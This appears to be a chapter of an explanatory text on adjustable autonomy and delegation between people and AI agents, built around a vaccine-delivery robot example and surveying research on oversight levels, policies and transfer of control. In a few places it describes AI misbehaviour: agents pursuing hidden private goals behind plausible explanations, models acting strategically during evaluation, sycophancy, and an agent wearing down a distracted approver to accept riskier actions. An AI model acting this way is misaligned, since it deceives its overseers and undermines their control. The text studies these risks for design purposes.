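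They expect most such conflicts to end quickly, because the delegatee means well and the delegator has usually entitled it, perhaps tacitly, to take some initiative. Entitlement here means that both parties know the delegator has committed itself not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. But they identify three reasons why a delegator may still object.

The dispatcher may object to A's change of route because it disrupts coordination. If B is waiting on Market Street to give A the syringes, A's better route spoils the larger plan. The dispatcher may also disagree about what the change will achieve, perhaps because the river road floods at high tide. Or the objection may be about rank, if the dispatcher doesn't let robots change routes at all, however good the alternative.

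The argument for letting A change the route rests on five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. The dispatcher chose Market Street only as a means of getting the vaccines to the clinic on time. This is often true of instructions about routes, but a route can serve several purposes. The dispatcher may want A to meet B or stay away from a school, and may not have mentioned it because the order seemed clear enough.

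2. A knows something relevant that the dispatcher did not know when giving the order. A does know about the stalls. However, the dispatcher may know about the tide, and A's superior knowledge of one street doesn't make it better informed about the whole delivery.

3. A can judge which route would serve the dispatcher better. That takes a good picture of the dispatcher's goals as well as a good map. If A wrongly assumes that the dispatcher cares most about speed, it can calculate the travel times perfectly and still choose the wrong road.

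4. Asking first would cost too much. If the dispatcher is out of reach and the vaccines are getting warm, it would. On an ordinary morning, a message takes a few seconds, and A could send it while still driving towards the junction.

5. The dispatcher has entitled A to make changes of this kind. The dispatcher might well have agreed if A had asked, but that isn't the same as having agreed. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that authority to act for someone cannot come from their passive use of a system or broad acceptance of generic terms. By that standard, a line about "route optimisation" in the manufacturer's conditions would not entitle A to take the river road.

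If all five premises hold, stopping A would uphold the wording of the order but undermine its purpose. The premise about asking fails most often, because the dispatcher can usually be reached. The argument therefore mainly supports acting first when contact is lost or waiting would ruin the delivery. In other cases, it supports proposing the river road.

The dispatcher can prevent much of the trouble by making clear which parts of an order matter. If the route matters, the dispatcher can give the reason, as in "Go by Market Street, because B is waiting there". If it doesn't, the dispatcher can add "any route will do" so that A knows it may choose. A must still judge what the dispatcher wants, since nobody can list every purpose in advance.

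### Learning when to trust one's own judgement

In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction* (2021), Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a simulated experiment with a robot that builds a model of its user, including goals the user has not stated, and uses the model to decide how to help. The robot also learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive the user and build that model, which they call self-trust.

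These abilities gradually got worse during the experiment. Cantucci and colleagues report that the robot still maintained a trustworthy collaboration and high user satisfaction because it learned its own level of self-trust. The journal version, *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (2022), presents the experiment as the first in a series on the same design.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose literal help always gives the dispatcher 6 units of satisfaction. Critical help gives 9 if A has understood what the dispatcher wants and 2 if it hasn't. If A understands correctly with probability p, the expected satisfaction from critical help is:

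9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p

Critical help is worth giving when its expected value exceeds the 6 units that literal help delivers, which happens when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If A is right nine times in ten, critical help is worth 8.3 units on average. If its understanding deteriorates until it is right only four times in ten, the value falls to 4.8. The robot will then return to literal help only if it has learned its new success rate. If it still believes in the old one, it will keep changing routes and disappoint the dispatcher.

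In this example, self-trust limits the damage but doesn't repair the robot's understanding. The dispatcher avoids A's mistakes but loses the benefit of its initiative. The protection also depends on feedback, because A can't learn that it has become a poor judge unless the dispatcher tells it which changes were unwelcome. Going back to literal help is not safe when that help would be bad, as it would be if Market Street were blocked.

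A simulation can show that such a mechanism works as its designers intended, but not how people will feel when a robot replaces what they asked for with something it rates as better. Work with human participants began with a pilot, described in *Collaborative Autonomy* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022), in which 26 people met Nao, a small humanoid robot acting as a museum assistant. The larger museum study by Cantucci and colleagues involved 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome.

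Nao asked each visitor which artistic periods they liked most and least, how much detail they wanted and how well they tolerated crowds. Each visitor then took two virtual tours on a screen, in varying order. In one, Nao gave literal help by choosing the most relevant works from the period the visitor had requested. In the other, it gave critical help by weighing the works' relevance against simulated crowding in the rooms, and could choose works from other periods. To imitate a crowd, the researchers added visual noise to pictures and background sound to Nao's descriptions.

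The researchers expected visitors to prefer critical help in every respect. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the tour rose from 3.17 with literal help to 3.52 with critical help, but average satisfaction with the robot's behaviour fell from 3.82 to 3.48. The visitors seem to have liked the tour but disliked how the robot chose it.

The wording of the questions makes this reading less certain. The researchers measured satisfaction with Nao's behaviour by asking visitors how satisfied they were with its choice compared with the artistic habits they had expressed at the start. Critical help departed from those preferences by design, so visitors may just have been reporting the mismatch. The better score for the tour may also be partly due to quieter rooms and clearer pictures. That would still be a success for critical help, since avoiding crowds was part of its purpose, but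 it would be little evidence of Nao's ability to guess people's taste in art.

Neither score measures whether the visitors would have let Nao choose for them again. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) distinguish trust as an attitude from trust as behaviour, such as delegating a task, and note that features that affect the attitude may not affect the behaviour.

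### Passing on authority with the task

AI agents built on large language models can now break a job into parts and hand them to other programs or to people. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026) argue that current delegation methods rely on simple rules and cope badly with changes and unexpected failures. They propose a framework in which delegation involves a sequence of decisions about who does what and a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The framework also requires clear roles, limits and intentions, and ways for the parties to establish trust.

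In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, delegators already hand over decisions and checks as well as actions. Tomašev and colleagues give more weight to what the delegatee may do on the delegator's behalf and who must answer for the result. Suppose the dispatcher gives the vaccine delivery to A, and A passes the last stretch to B. B needs authority to sign for entry at the clinic, or it can't get in. Somebody must also be responsible for keeping the box cold, and somebody must be accountable if it arrives warm. If A and B each assume that the other has these duties, nobody will check the temperature.

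Responsibility here means having a duty, whereas in Hexmoor's account it means being willing to make an effort. Accountability is harder to transfer to a machine. B can keep a record of what it did, and the dispatcher can stop entrusting it with vaccines, but B can't compensate the clinic. In practice, a person or company would have to remain answerable. This fits Mateescu's description of delegation in organisations as redistributing responsibility without removing it.

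The framework also describes tasks by features that affect how much freedom is safe, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. If the river road turns out badly, A can usually turn back, so the dispatcher can let it experiment. If A leaves the vaccines outside a closed clinic, they may spoil before anyone can recover them. A sensible dispatcher could therefore let A choose the route but require approval for any change to where it leaves the box.

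Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in rank, experience and ability discouraged communication and led to errors. A senior party may overestimate what a junior one knows and give vague instructions, while the junior party may be afraid to object. AI agents may have a similar problem because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever they are dealing with, and a bias towards following instructions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but a steeper gradient could also discourage an agent from reporting a mistake it has noticed. The dispatcher needs to keep the final decision about the vaccines while making it easy for B to report that the clinic is closed.

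They also use the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In a chain of delegation, a wide zone lets small misunderstandings grow. For example, the dispatcher tells A to leave the vaccines "with the clinic", A tells B to leave them "at the clinic", and B puts them on the back step, where the sun ruins them even though each robot has given literal help.

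They propose that agents recognise when an apparently safe request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a human. This is more cautious than critical help, because the agent raises the problem before acting on its own solution. One question from B would have saved the vaccines. If B questioned every instruction, though, there would be little point in delegating to it, so B would still need to judge which ambiguities matter.

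Falcone and Castelfranchi's analysis of collaborative conflicts leaves out the delegatee's private goals. Tomašev and colleagues address them through the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates to an agent whose motives differ from their own. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models behaved strategically during training or evaluation. They expect the problem to change as agents begin to act for many different people and organisations. A might then take the river road because a café there pays A's owner for robots that pass by. This could look exactly like critical help to the dispatcher, and A could give the same explanation about market stalls. The dispatcher would need to check the stalls independently before treating the conflict as collaborative.

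Such checks take time, and a dispatcher who can follow two robots closely may be unable to follow forty. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit to the span of control in human organisations, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They propose matching oversight to the task, with fixed checks in stable conditions and human intervention as problems arise in uncertain ones. The human must still be able to judge those problems. Mateescu warns that repeated delegation can erode this ability. For example, a dispatcher who has left every route to the robots for a year may forget that the river road floods at high tide. Mateescu considers delegation legitimate only if it preserves the human's ability to judge.

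## Shares in a decision and limits on action

A dispatcher with forty robots needs a way to record how much freedom each robot has. Researchers have recorded it as an agent's share in a decision, as rules about what the agent may do, and as a level on a scale. A change that is obvious in one kind of record may not appear in another.

### Who decides and who must comply

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, treat autonomy as control over a decision. Like Castelfranchi, they count control by any other agent, not just by a human. They also require the agent to be actively pursuing a goal, so a robot parked in the depot has no autonomy over a delivery it isn't trying to make.

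No agent is free from all outside influence, so Barber and Martin classify influences by what they mainly change. Suppose the dispatcher wants robot B to stay off the bridge. Parking a van across it would change B's environment, telling B that the bridge is closed would change its beliefs, and ordering B to take the ferry would change its task. Barber and Martin treat this last kind of influence as central to autonomy. Martin and Barber (2006) add in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* that influencing an agent's beliefs affects its autonomy only indirectly, because the agent still has to interpret what it hears.

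On this view, a dispatcher who tells B that the bridge is closed has not imposed the new route, which seems right if the message is true. But a dispatcher who sends false reports until B chooses the desired route controls B about as effectively as one who gives orders, and B still counts as making its own decision. Barber and Martin accept that it can be difficult to trace a change inside an agent to a particular intervention, especially for someone who doesn't know how the agent works.

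One approach measures an agent's autonomy separately for each goal, by how little other agents take part in deciding how to pursue it. By this measure, a thermostat is autonomous about keeping a room within a temperature range, but not about choosing the range. On this view, people who disagree about whether the thermostat is autonomous overall are disagreeing about which goal matters more.

Martin and Barber record an arrangement as three sets, (D, G, C). D contains the agents that make the decision, G contains the goals they are deciding about, and C contains the agents that must carry out the decision. Suppose A has vaccines for the clinic and B has a parcel for the pharmacy. Both must cross a narrow bridge with a gate that only A can open.

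| Arrangement | D | G | C | What happens at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Dispatcher | Both deliveries | A and B | The dispatcher tells A to open the gate and let B through first |
| Consensus | A and B | Both deliveries | A and B | The robots exchange proposals and vote, with a fixed rule for ties |
| Local decision, A | A | A's delivery | A | A opens the gate and crosses when it likes |
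| Local decision, B | B | B's delivery | B | B follows A through if the gate is open, and otherwise goes the long way round |

The slides for *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber, Martin and Graser, 2002) place these styles on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that only obeys is at 0, an agent in a consensus is in between, and an agent that decides alone is at 1, whether or not it also commands others. A robot that manages only itself therefore gets the same number as one that gives orders to the whole fleet. The three sets differ for these two robots because C lists everyone who must comply.

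The record also separates having a goal from sharing decisions about it. If A and B are planning together and A's radio fails, the consensus ends, but each robot keeps its own delivery as a goal and can carry on alone. Martin and Barber contrast this with theories of joint intention, in which agents commit to the goal and to working together in a single step, so if one commitment ends, the other does too.

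### Changing the arrangement during the work

In Martin and Barber's system, agents can replace one arrangement with another while they work. An agent proposes a new arrangement, and the others accept it, reject it or make a counter-proposal. A final message confirms whether they have reached an agreement. Each agent rates a possible change as follows:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

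Benefit is the expected improvement in performance. Cost includes the messages needed to make the change and a penalty for breaking the existing agreement. Feasibility is 1 if the agents involved can communicate and 0 if they can't. If B can communicate with A and expects a benefit of 0.4 from switching to consensus with A, at a cost of 0.15, the desirability is 0.25. Because this is above zero, B proposes the change. In a tunnel with no radio signal, the desirability would be zero and B would keep the existing agreement.

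The penalty makes agents less likely to keep revising their arrangements in response to each other, but an agent can still end a shared arrangement just by telling the others. The penalty applies only to the agent that leaves. If B drops out when A is already waiting at the gate, A has lost time and gets no compensation.

Martin and Barber tested this system on three simulated ships. Each ship had a radar, and a software agent set its frequency. Radars interfere with each other when they are close together and use similar frequencies, so the agents tried to keep total interference low. A fourth ship in the middle had a weaker radar that no agent controlled.

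The agents could all decide alone, all vote, or all follow one master. In two mixed arrangements, one agent decided alone while the other two either voted or had one command the other. Martin and Barber ran every arrangement 200 times in each of 72 situations, which varied in the distance between the ships, whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense each other's positions, and whether interference travelled in all directions or only north.

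No arrangement was best in every situation. Deciding alone was best in 44 per cent of the situations and voting by all three agents in 13 per cent. A master with one follower, alongside an independent agent, was also best in 13 per cent, and a single master over both others in 4 per cent. The remaining 26 per cent had no clear winner. Voting tended to do well when the agents could communicate, and deciding alone when they couldn't. An agent deciding alone could also change frequency faster, in one round of processing, compared with two for a master and its followers and three for a vote.

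A second experiment used 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations. In each situation, the adaptive agents moved to the best arrangement they could reach. In all 20 scenarios, they had less interference than agents with any fixed arrangement. They also did better than agents that switched at random, so the benefit came from how they chose arrangements, not just from switching.

The adaptive agents had a large advantage, though, because they could look up how every arrangement had performed in every situation. With that information, they could have done worse mainly through losses from switching arrangements, and the experiment shows that these losses did not cancel the benefit when each situation lasted far longer than a changeover. Martin and Barber report that agents with a simple set of rules achieved similar results, which makes the method more practical.

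The arrangements also differed in how the agents searched for a solution. An agent deciding alone would sometimes accept a solution with up to 15 per cent more interference in the hope of finding a better one later, while a master never accepted a worse one. Part of the difference in performance may therefore come from the search method rather than from who made the decision. Martin and Barber warn against using their results to predict which arrangement will suit another system.

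They also used identical software agents and no people, deliberately leaving out trust, safety and differences in ability, all of which a dispatcher must consider. The finding that applies most directly to the delivery service is that changing arrangements is worthwhile only if conditions change, the agents have time to respond, and different conditions favour different arrangements by a useful margin.

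### Rules about what an agent may do

An agent can make a decision alone and still have few options. KAoS, a software framework from Boeing and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, sets such limits on agents' actions. *Adjustable Autonomy and Teamwork for the Personal Satellite Assistant*, by Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues, describes an early plan to use KAoS for a softball-sized flying robot that would help astronauts inside a spacecraft.

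Bradshaw and colleagues list several ways to vary the robot's autonomy. Its controllers can change which commands it may execute, which subsystems it may run by itself, how long it may operate alone, and when it may override a person, for example if an astronaut is about to steer it into a wall. They wanted people to spend as little attention as possible on the robot while still feeling confident that nothing would go wrong. The paper describes how this was meant to work but offers no evidence that it did, because at that stage they had a simulation and a prototype floating on an air table.

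KAoS expresses limits as policies, which are rules that people can change while an agent is running, without rewriting the agent's program. An authorisation policy permits or forbids an action. An obligation policy requires an action or removes the requirement. What an agent may do is therefore separate from what it can do, and the agent's real options are the actions that belong to both sets:

options = possible actions ∩ permitted actions

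Suppose B reaches the market square at eleven. A policy forbids robots from crossing while the market is open. At noon the market closes, and the dispatcher replaces the ban with permission to cross.

| Action | Can B do it? | May B do it at eleven? | May B do it after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take the river road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross the square | Yes | No | Yes |
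| Climb the steps | No | Yes | Yes |

At eleven, B's options are to wait or take the river road. The new policy adds crossing the square. Permission to climb the steps makes no difference, because B has wheels. The dispatcher could send somebody to lift B up the steps, which would change the set of possible actions without changing the policies.

An obligation can narrow the options again. If the dispatcher requires B to report by radio before it crosses, and the radio has failed, B is still able and permitted to cross, but crossing would break the obligation. The dispatcher should decide in advance whether B must then wait, so that B doesn't have to choose between making the delivery and following the rule.

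The change at noon would not appear in Martin and Barber's record. B is the only decision-maker before and after it, the goal is the same, and B is still the one who must carry out the decision. If the dispatcher instead took over the choice of route without changing what B may do, only the record of decision-makers would change. The ban was arguably an intervention in B's decision, but the three sets cannot record it. Martin and Barber mention vetoes and requirements to share information or get approval as possible additions to their scheme.

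Policies are more precise about actions, but somebody has to describe the actions correctly. If the ban mentions the square but not the covered arcade beside it, B may drive through a crowded arcade without breaking any rule. The dispatcher could instead forbid everything the policies don't expressly permit. B would then stay out of the arcade, but would also stop in any harmless situation that nobody had thought of.

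An agent may also violate a written policy. Suppose the dispatcher forbids B to leave the north bank, but B sometimes crosses the river because its planning program gives more weight to speed than to the ban. The dispatcher then needs a way to enforce the limit.

KAoS was designed with this in mind, and uses separate software to enforce policies whether or not the agent cooperates. For B, the most secure method would be a barrier at the edge of the square, which would remove crossing from the set of possible actions. But it would stop B from crossing even in an emergency, when the dispatcher might want it to break the rule.

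### Scales of levels

A scale reduces all this to a single position. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early example in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles that people controlled from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000 in roughly this form:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
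3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto its choice before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

Between levels 5 and 6, the default when the human doesn't respond changes from waiting to acting. If the dispatcher is away, B waits at the kerb at level 5 but crosses the road at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same and only its duty to inform the human changes. The scale therefore combines two quantities that a designer might want to set separately, for example to let a robot make every decision itself but require it to report each one.

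*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases a newer scale on the user's role. The user is the person or AI agent who made the original request. If A asks B to collect a parcel, A is B's user, and B doesn't become A's user by asking which door to go to.

At the first level, the user is an operator. The dispatcher plans the journey and B helps when asked, perhaps by suggesting a side street, but acts only after the dispatcher approves. At the second level, the user is a collaborator. The dispatcher and B plan together and divide the work, and the dispatcher can edit B's plan or take over the steering at any time.

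At the third level, the user is a consultant. B now plans and carries out the delivery, and asks the dispatcher for preferences and local knowledge. It might ask, "Is it more important to arrive early or to keep the parcel dry?" The dispatcher can pause B or request changes, but may have no way to steer it directly. At the fourth level, the user is an approver. B contacts the dispatcher only about problems it cannot solve alone or actions that need permission. It might say, "I'm going to use the river road. Is that all right?"

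At the fifth level, the user is an observer. The dispatcher can only read B's activity log and press an emergency stop button. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It allows exceptions where the agent works in a closed environment or where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

A subtler danger at the fourth level is that a dispatcher who approves thirty requests an hour may stop reading them, so that the approval no longer protects anyone. An agent with goals of its own could exploit this by gradually getting a bored user to approve riskier actions, even though the user's formal control would be the same as before.

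### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* claims that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. As an illustration, it describes one agent handling the same research request at all five levels, with the same model, tools and surroundings but a different share of the work left to the user. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult somebody before every action, and an agent that can only do arithmetic can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

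This is close to the distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency, and it gives developers a responsibility they might prefer to avoid. B stopped asking for approval because somebody decided to remove the requirement, so a manufacturer can't attribute the change merely to B becoming better at driving.

According to the essay, an agent's capability and its level of autonomy are not completely separate. A robot at the consultant level has to recognise which questions the dispatcher can usefully answer and when to ask them. Even at the operator level, an agent has to notice when a choice depends on the user's preferences. Capability therefore affects how well an agent works at each level, although it doesn't determine which level the developer should choose.

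The essay proposes autonomy certificates to make this choice public. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

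A new tool or a new setting could change the agent's behaviour, so the developer would have to renew the certificate. For example, if B were certified to deliver parcels on quiet streets, the manufacturer could not fit it with an arm and send it into a hospital under the same certificate.

Certificates could help other developers as well as regulators. A manufacturer planning to combine A with another company's robot could check whether that robot will wait for instructions or act without them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that agents all at the first level would wait for each other to assign tasks, while agents all at the fifth might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or correct them. The paper predicts that a mixture of levels, or many agents at the collaborator level, would work better.

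In the proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more extensive help, until it does. The testers then assign the agent a level based on the least help it needed.

The test measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without help. The test works for an agent that fails alone because it stops to ask for permission. But suppose A drives at night without asking anybody, misses half the addresses because of its poor camera, and succeeds only when the dispatcher advises it. The test would place A at the consultant level, even though A consults nobody and would drive just as freely after receiving its certificate. Testers could avoid this mistake by also recording what A does when it needs help and nobody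 offers any.

### What a single scale leaves out

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that most work on adjustable autonomy focuses on who controls a task and who performs it, and neglects how teammates depend on each other while they work. They accept self-sufficiency and self-directedness as two dimensions of an agent and add a third, support for interdependence, which includes the agent's ability to help others who depend on it and to cope with its own dependence on others.

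The partners' abilities have to match, because adding a skill to one achieves nothing if the other can't use it. If A needs to know where B is, B must be able to report its position. If the dispatcher can help B choose a route, B's navigation program must be able to accept advice.

Two versions of B could both be at the approver level, planning their own routes and asking the dispatcher before doing anything risky. One of them also tells A when it is running late and takes A's warnings about ice into account. A scale based on the dispatcher's role would rate both versions the same, even though the difference would affect A while waiting at the gate with the vaccines getting warm.

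A's dependence on the late message is soft because A can do its job without the message. Johnson and colleagues also identify monitoring dependencies. If A can't leave the gate until B arrives, A has to watch for B or wait for a signal, and B may need to make its progress visible.

Johnson and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how people handle such dependencies. Twelve people, in teams of various sizes, searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a required order. Players could see only the room they were in but could talk freely. Updates on progress and block locations typically made up about 60 per cent of their communication. This share increased as the required order became more complex, and progress updates became the most common kind of message.

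The players often exchanged information about where the blocks were, though they could have finished without doing so. This supports the claim that soft dependencies matter to people. It doesn't show that a robot designed around them would perform better, since all the players were human and the study didn't compare teams that could share such information with teams that couldn't. Johnson and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from it.

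Johnson and colleagues also argue that every robot will sometimes fail in ways its designers did not expect, and that more autonomy can't rescue a robot whose autonomy has just failed, though a teammate might. This is a persuasive argument that robots need help, but it is less useful for deciding how much a designer should do to provide it. For a robot that carries leaflets and rarely fails, a phone number on the lid may be enough. They say that their approach is aimed at demanding roles, such as carers and co-workers, and not at machines that still struggle with basic autonomy.

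Simple scales have practical advantages over detailed descriptions of a team. A dispatcher can set forty robots to the approver level in a few seconds and remember what it means, and a new employee can learn five roles in an afternoon. Certificates set a maximum level, so they need levels that can be ranked. Without a ranking, an inspector could not easily tell whether a robot that reports more but asks less has exceeded its limit.

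The objection also applies to the other ways of recording autonomy, though not equally. The sets (D, G, C) show which agents share a decision but not what they should tell each other afterwards. KAoS can cover more of this, because an obligation can require B to tell A whenever B is more than five minutes late. But KAoS can't make A use the message well, because that requires a navigation program or planner that can respond to it.

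The delivery service could therefore start with the level and add a few policies where the robots depend on each other. The dispatcher might set both robots to the approver level and require each to report delays to the other. At the bridge, neither robot can plan sensibly without knowing what the other will do, so A and B could decide together there and go back to deciding alone once they reach the far bank.

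## When to hand over a decision

At the approver level, robot A plans its own route but asks the dispatcher before it does anything risky. That setting doesn't specify what A should do if no answer comes. Suppose A has to choose between two roads to the bridge, and the shorter one may be under water. Only the dispatcher can see the tide gauge. B is waiting at the gate, which only A can open. If A waits while the dispatcher is at lunch, B could lose an hour, but if A chooses by itself, it could get stuck in the flood.

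In a method that Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel described in 1999, A would hand the decision to the dispatcher only if doing so had a higher expected utility than deciding alone. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) calls this a one-shot transfer of control. Other researchers had proposed that an agent should hand over a decision when it is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when it lacks the ability to decide. Most of this work concerned one agent and one user, and researchers often assumed that the user would reply promptly. In a team, a missing reply also delays everyone whose work depends on the decision.

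### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replace the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of two kinds of action. The agent can transfer the decision to a person or another agent, or take it back, and it can set a time limit on each transfer. It can also change a commitment to its team to gain time. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

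H stands for the human, R for the robot itself and D for a change to the team's commitments. In the strategy H(5) R, A asks the dispatcher, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. In H D H R, A asks the dispatcher, tells B to make another delivery before coming to the gate, gives the dispatcher more time, and finally decides for itself. The one-shot choices are the two shortest strategies, H (asking and waiting for ever) and R (acting at once).

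An agent that can take back control can use decision-makers it could not otherwise rely on, such as an expert who is often away from the desk. Being able to take back control also helps when the agent can't tell whether its request has arrived. If it emails a dispatcher, for example, it may never learn whether anybody opened the message.

### How long to wait

The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by each moment, how much the delay costs, and what it costs to change the team's plans. Leaving aside changes of plan for now, suppose A asks the dispatcher and takes control back at time T if it has heard nothing. The expected utility is:

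EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_R − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_R are the values of the human's decision and the robot's. W(t) is the value lost by waiting t minutes, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. The integral covers cases where the dispatcher replies by time T, and the last term covers cases where A has to decide.

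Suppose the dispatcher's decision is worth 10 and A's is worth 6. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so the average wait is two minutes and S(T) is e^(−0.5T). Waiting t minutes reduces the value of the decision by 0.2t², because B falls further and further behind with its other deliveries.

If A acts at once, it gets a utility of 6. If it waits without limit, it always gets the better decision, but the delay lowers its utility. With replies at a constant rate r, the average of t² is 2/r², which is 8 here, so the average loss from delay is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and the expected utility is 8.40. If A takes control back after five minutes, the formula gives an expected utility of 8.53.

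The time limit adds only 0.13 because the dispatcher answers within five minutes about 92 per cent of the time. The limit matters far more when the dispatcher is slow. At a rate of 0.1 replies a minute, waiting without limit has an expected utility of −30, because a few very long waits have extremely low utility. Asking and taking control back after one minute yields 6.19, slightly more than acting at once.

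Scerri and colleagues note that one can find the best time for a transfer by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. For this strategy, the derivative simplifies to:

dEU/dT = S(T) [r(Q_H − Q_R) − W′(T)]

Here r is the rate at which replies arrive if none has come yet, and W′(T) is the cost of waiting a little longer, per minute. The two sides balance when:

W′(T) = r(Q_H − Q_R)

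Replies arrive at a rate of 0.5 a minute, and a reply improves the decision by 4 units, so waiting gains A an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 units a minute. After T minutes, further delay loses 0.4T units a minute, which reaches 2 at five minutes. A should therefore wait up to five minutes for a reply.

If each minute of delay did the same amount of harm, the two sides of the rule would never change and A would have no reason to give up halfway. At 1 unit of harm a minute, A should wait as long as it takes, and at 3 units a minute it should act immediately. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that when the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely.

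The rule accounts only for the next moment, so it can mislead an agent when the reply rate changes. Suppose A knows that the dispatcher will be on the telephone for exactly three minutes and will then answer at once. The reply rate is zero during the call, so under the rule A would give up immediately and settle for 6. Waiting the three minutes would yield 8.2, after a loss of 1.8 for the delay. A has to compare whole strategies to find the better plan.

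### Buying more time

Suppose A has waited five minutes and can now tell B to make another delivery before coming to the gate. The extra driving lowers the payoff by 1, but the penalty for further waiting starts over, as if A had only just asked. Because replies arrive at a constant rate, the dispatcher is as likely to answer in the next five minutes as in the first five. A can therefore expect 8.53 from that point, or 7.53 after subtracting the extra driving, compared with 6 if it decides now. The penalty for the earlier waiting is the same either way.

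Changing the plan at that moment raises expected utility by 1.53, but A reaches that moment only 8 per cent of the time, so the longer strategy raises the expected utility at the outset only from 8.53 to 8.66. A second change five minutes later would also be worthwhile if it carried the same penalty. If B had by then become so busy that the penalty for another change was 3 units, A should decide for itself.

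Scerri and colleagues show that no fixed number of such changes is best in every situation. They also find that gaining time is most useful when the person has a moderate chance of replying. Extra time doesn't help if the dispatcher has gone home, and A doesn't need it if the dispatcher is about to reply.

An experiment with randomly generated teams tested whether long strategies were useful beyond the original application. Each team had 3 to 25 decision-makers with different abilities and reply rates, including one agent that could always decide instantly, but less well than the others. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision permanently to the most capable member. When waiting did great harm, it was usually to give that member a short chance to decide and then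 take control back. The longer strategies were mostly useful between these extremes. These results were calculated from the same equations that define a good strategy, assuming that the harm from waiting rises exponentially, so they don't test the model against real teams.

### Choosing with a Markov decision process

No one can work out every possible sequence by hand for a robot on the road, and the robot's circumstances may change after it has asked. Scerri and colleagues therefore use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices with uncertain results. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to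 every state.

In the basic version, the state records who has control, whether anybody has replied, and the time. The agent can transfer control, change the team's plans or wait. Its reward is the value of the decision when somebody makes one, minus penalties for waiting and for changing plans.

The standard way to find the policy is to work backwards from the end. Suppose A reconsiders its choice once a minute and pays for each minute in full, even if the dispatcher answers halfway through it. The chance of a reply within a minute is about 39 per cent. After four minutes, one more minute would cost 1.8, and the value of waiting is 0.39 × 10 + 0.61 × 6 − 1.8, or about 5.77. A should act. Knowing this, it can work out the value of waiting at three minutes, then at two, and so on back to the start:

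| Minutes already waited | Cost of one more minute | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 5.77 | 6 | Act |
| 3 | 1.4 | 6.17 | 6 | Wait |
| 2 | 1.0 | 6.68 | 6 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.6 | 7.39 | 6 | Wait |
| 0 | 0.2 | 8.21 | 6 | Ask and wait |

The values leave out waiting costs that A has already incurred. Under this policy, A gives up a minute earlier than in the exact calculation, because one-minute steps are too coarse for a decision this quick. Shorter steps would bring the answer closer to five minutes but would add states.

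The same method can handle changes that a fixed sequence would miss. If the state also includes the dispatcher's location, the policy can have A keep waiting while the dispatcher is at the desk and take back control as soon as the dispatcher leaves the building. One policy therefore contains many strategies, and the one A follows depends on what happens.

### The Electric Elves

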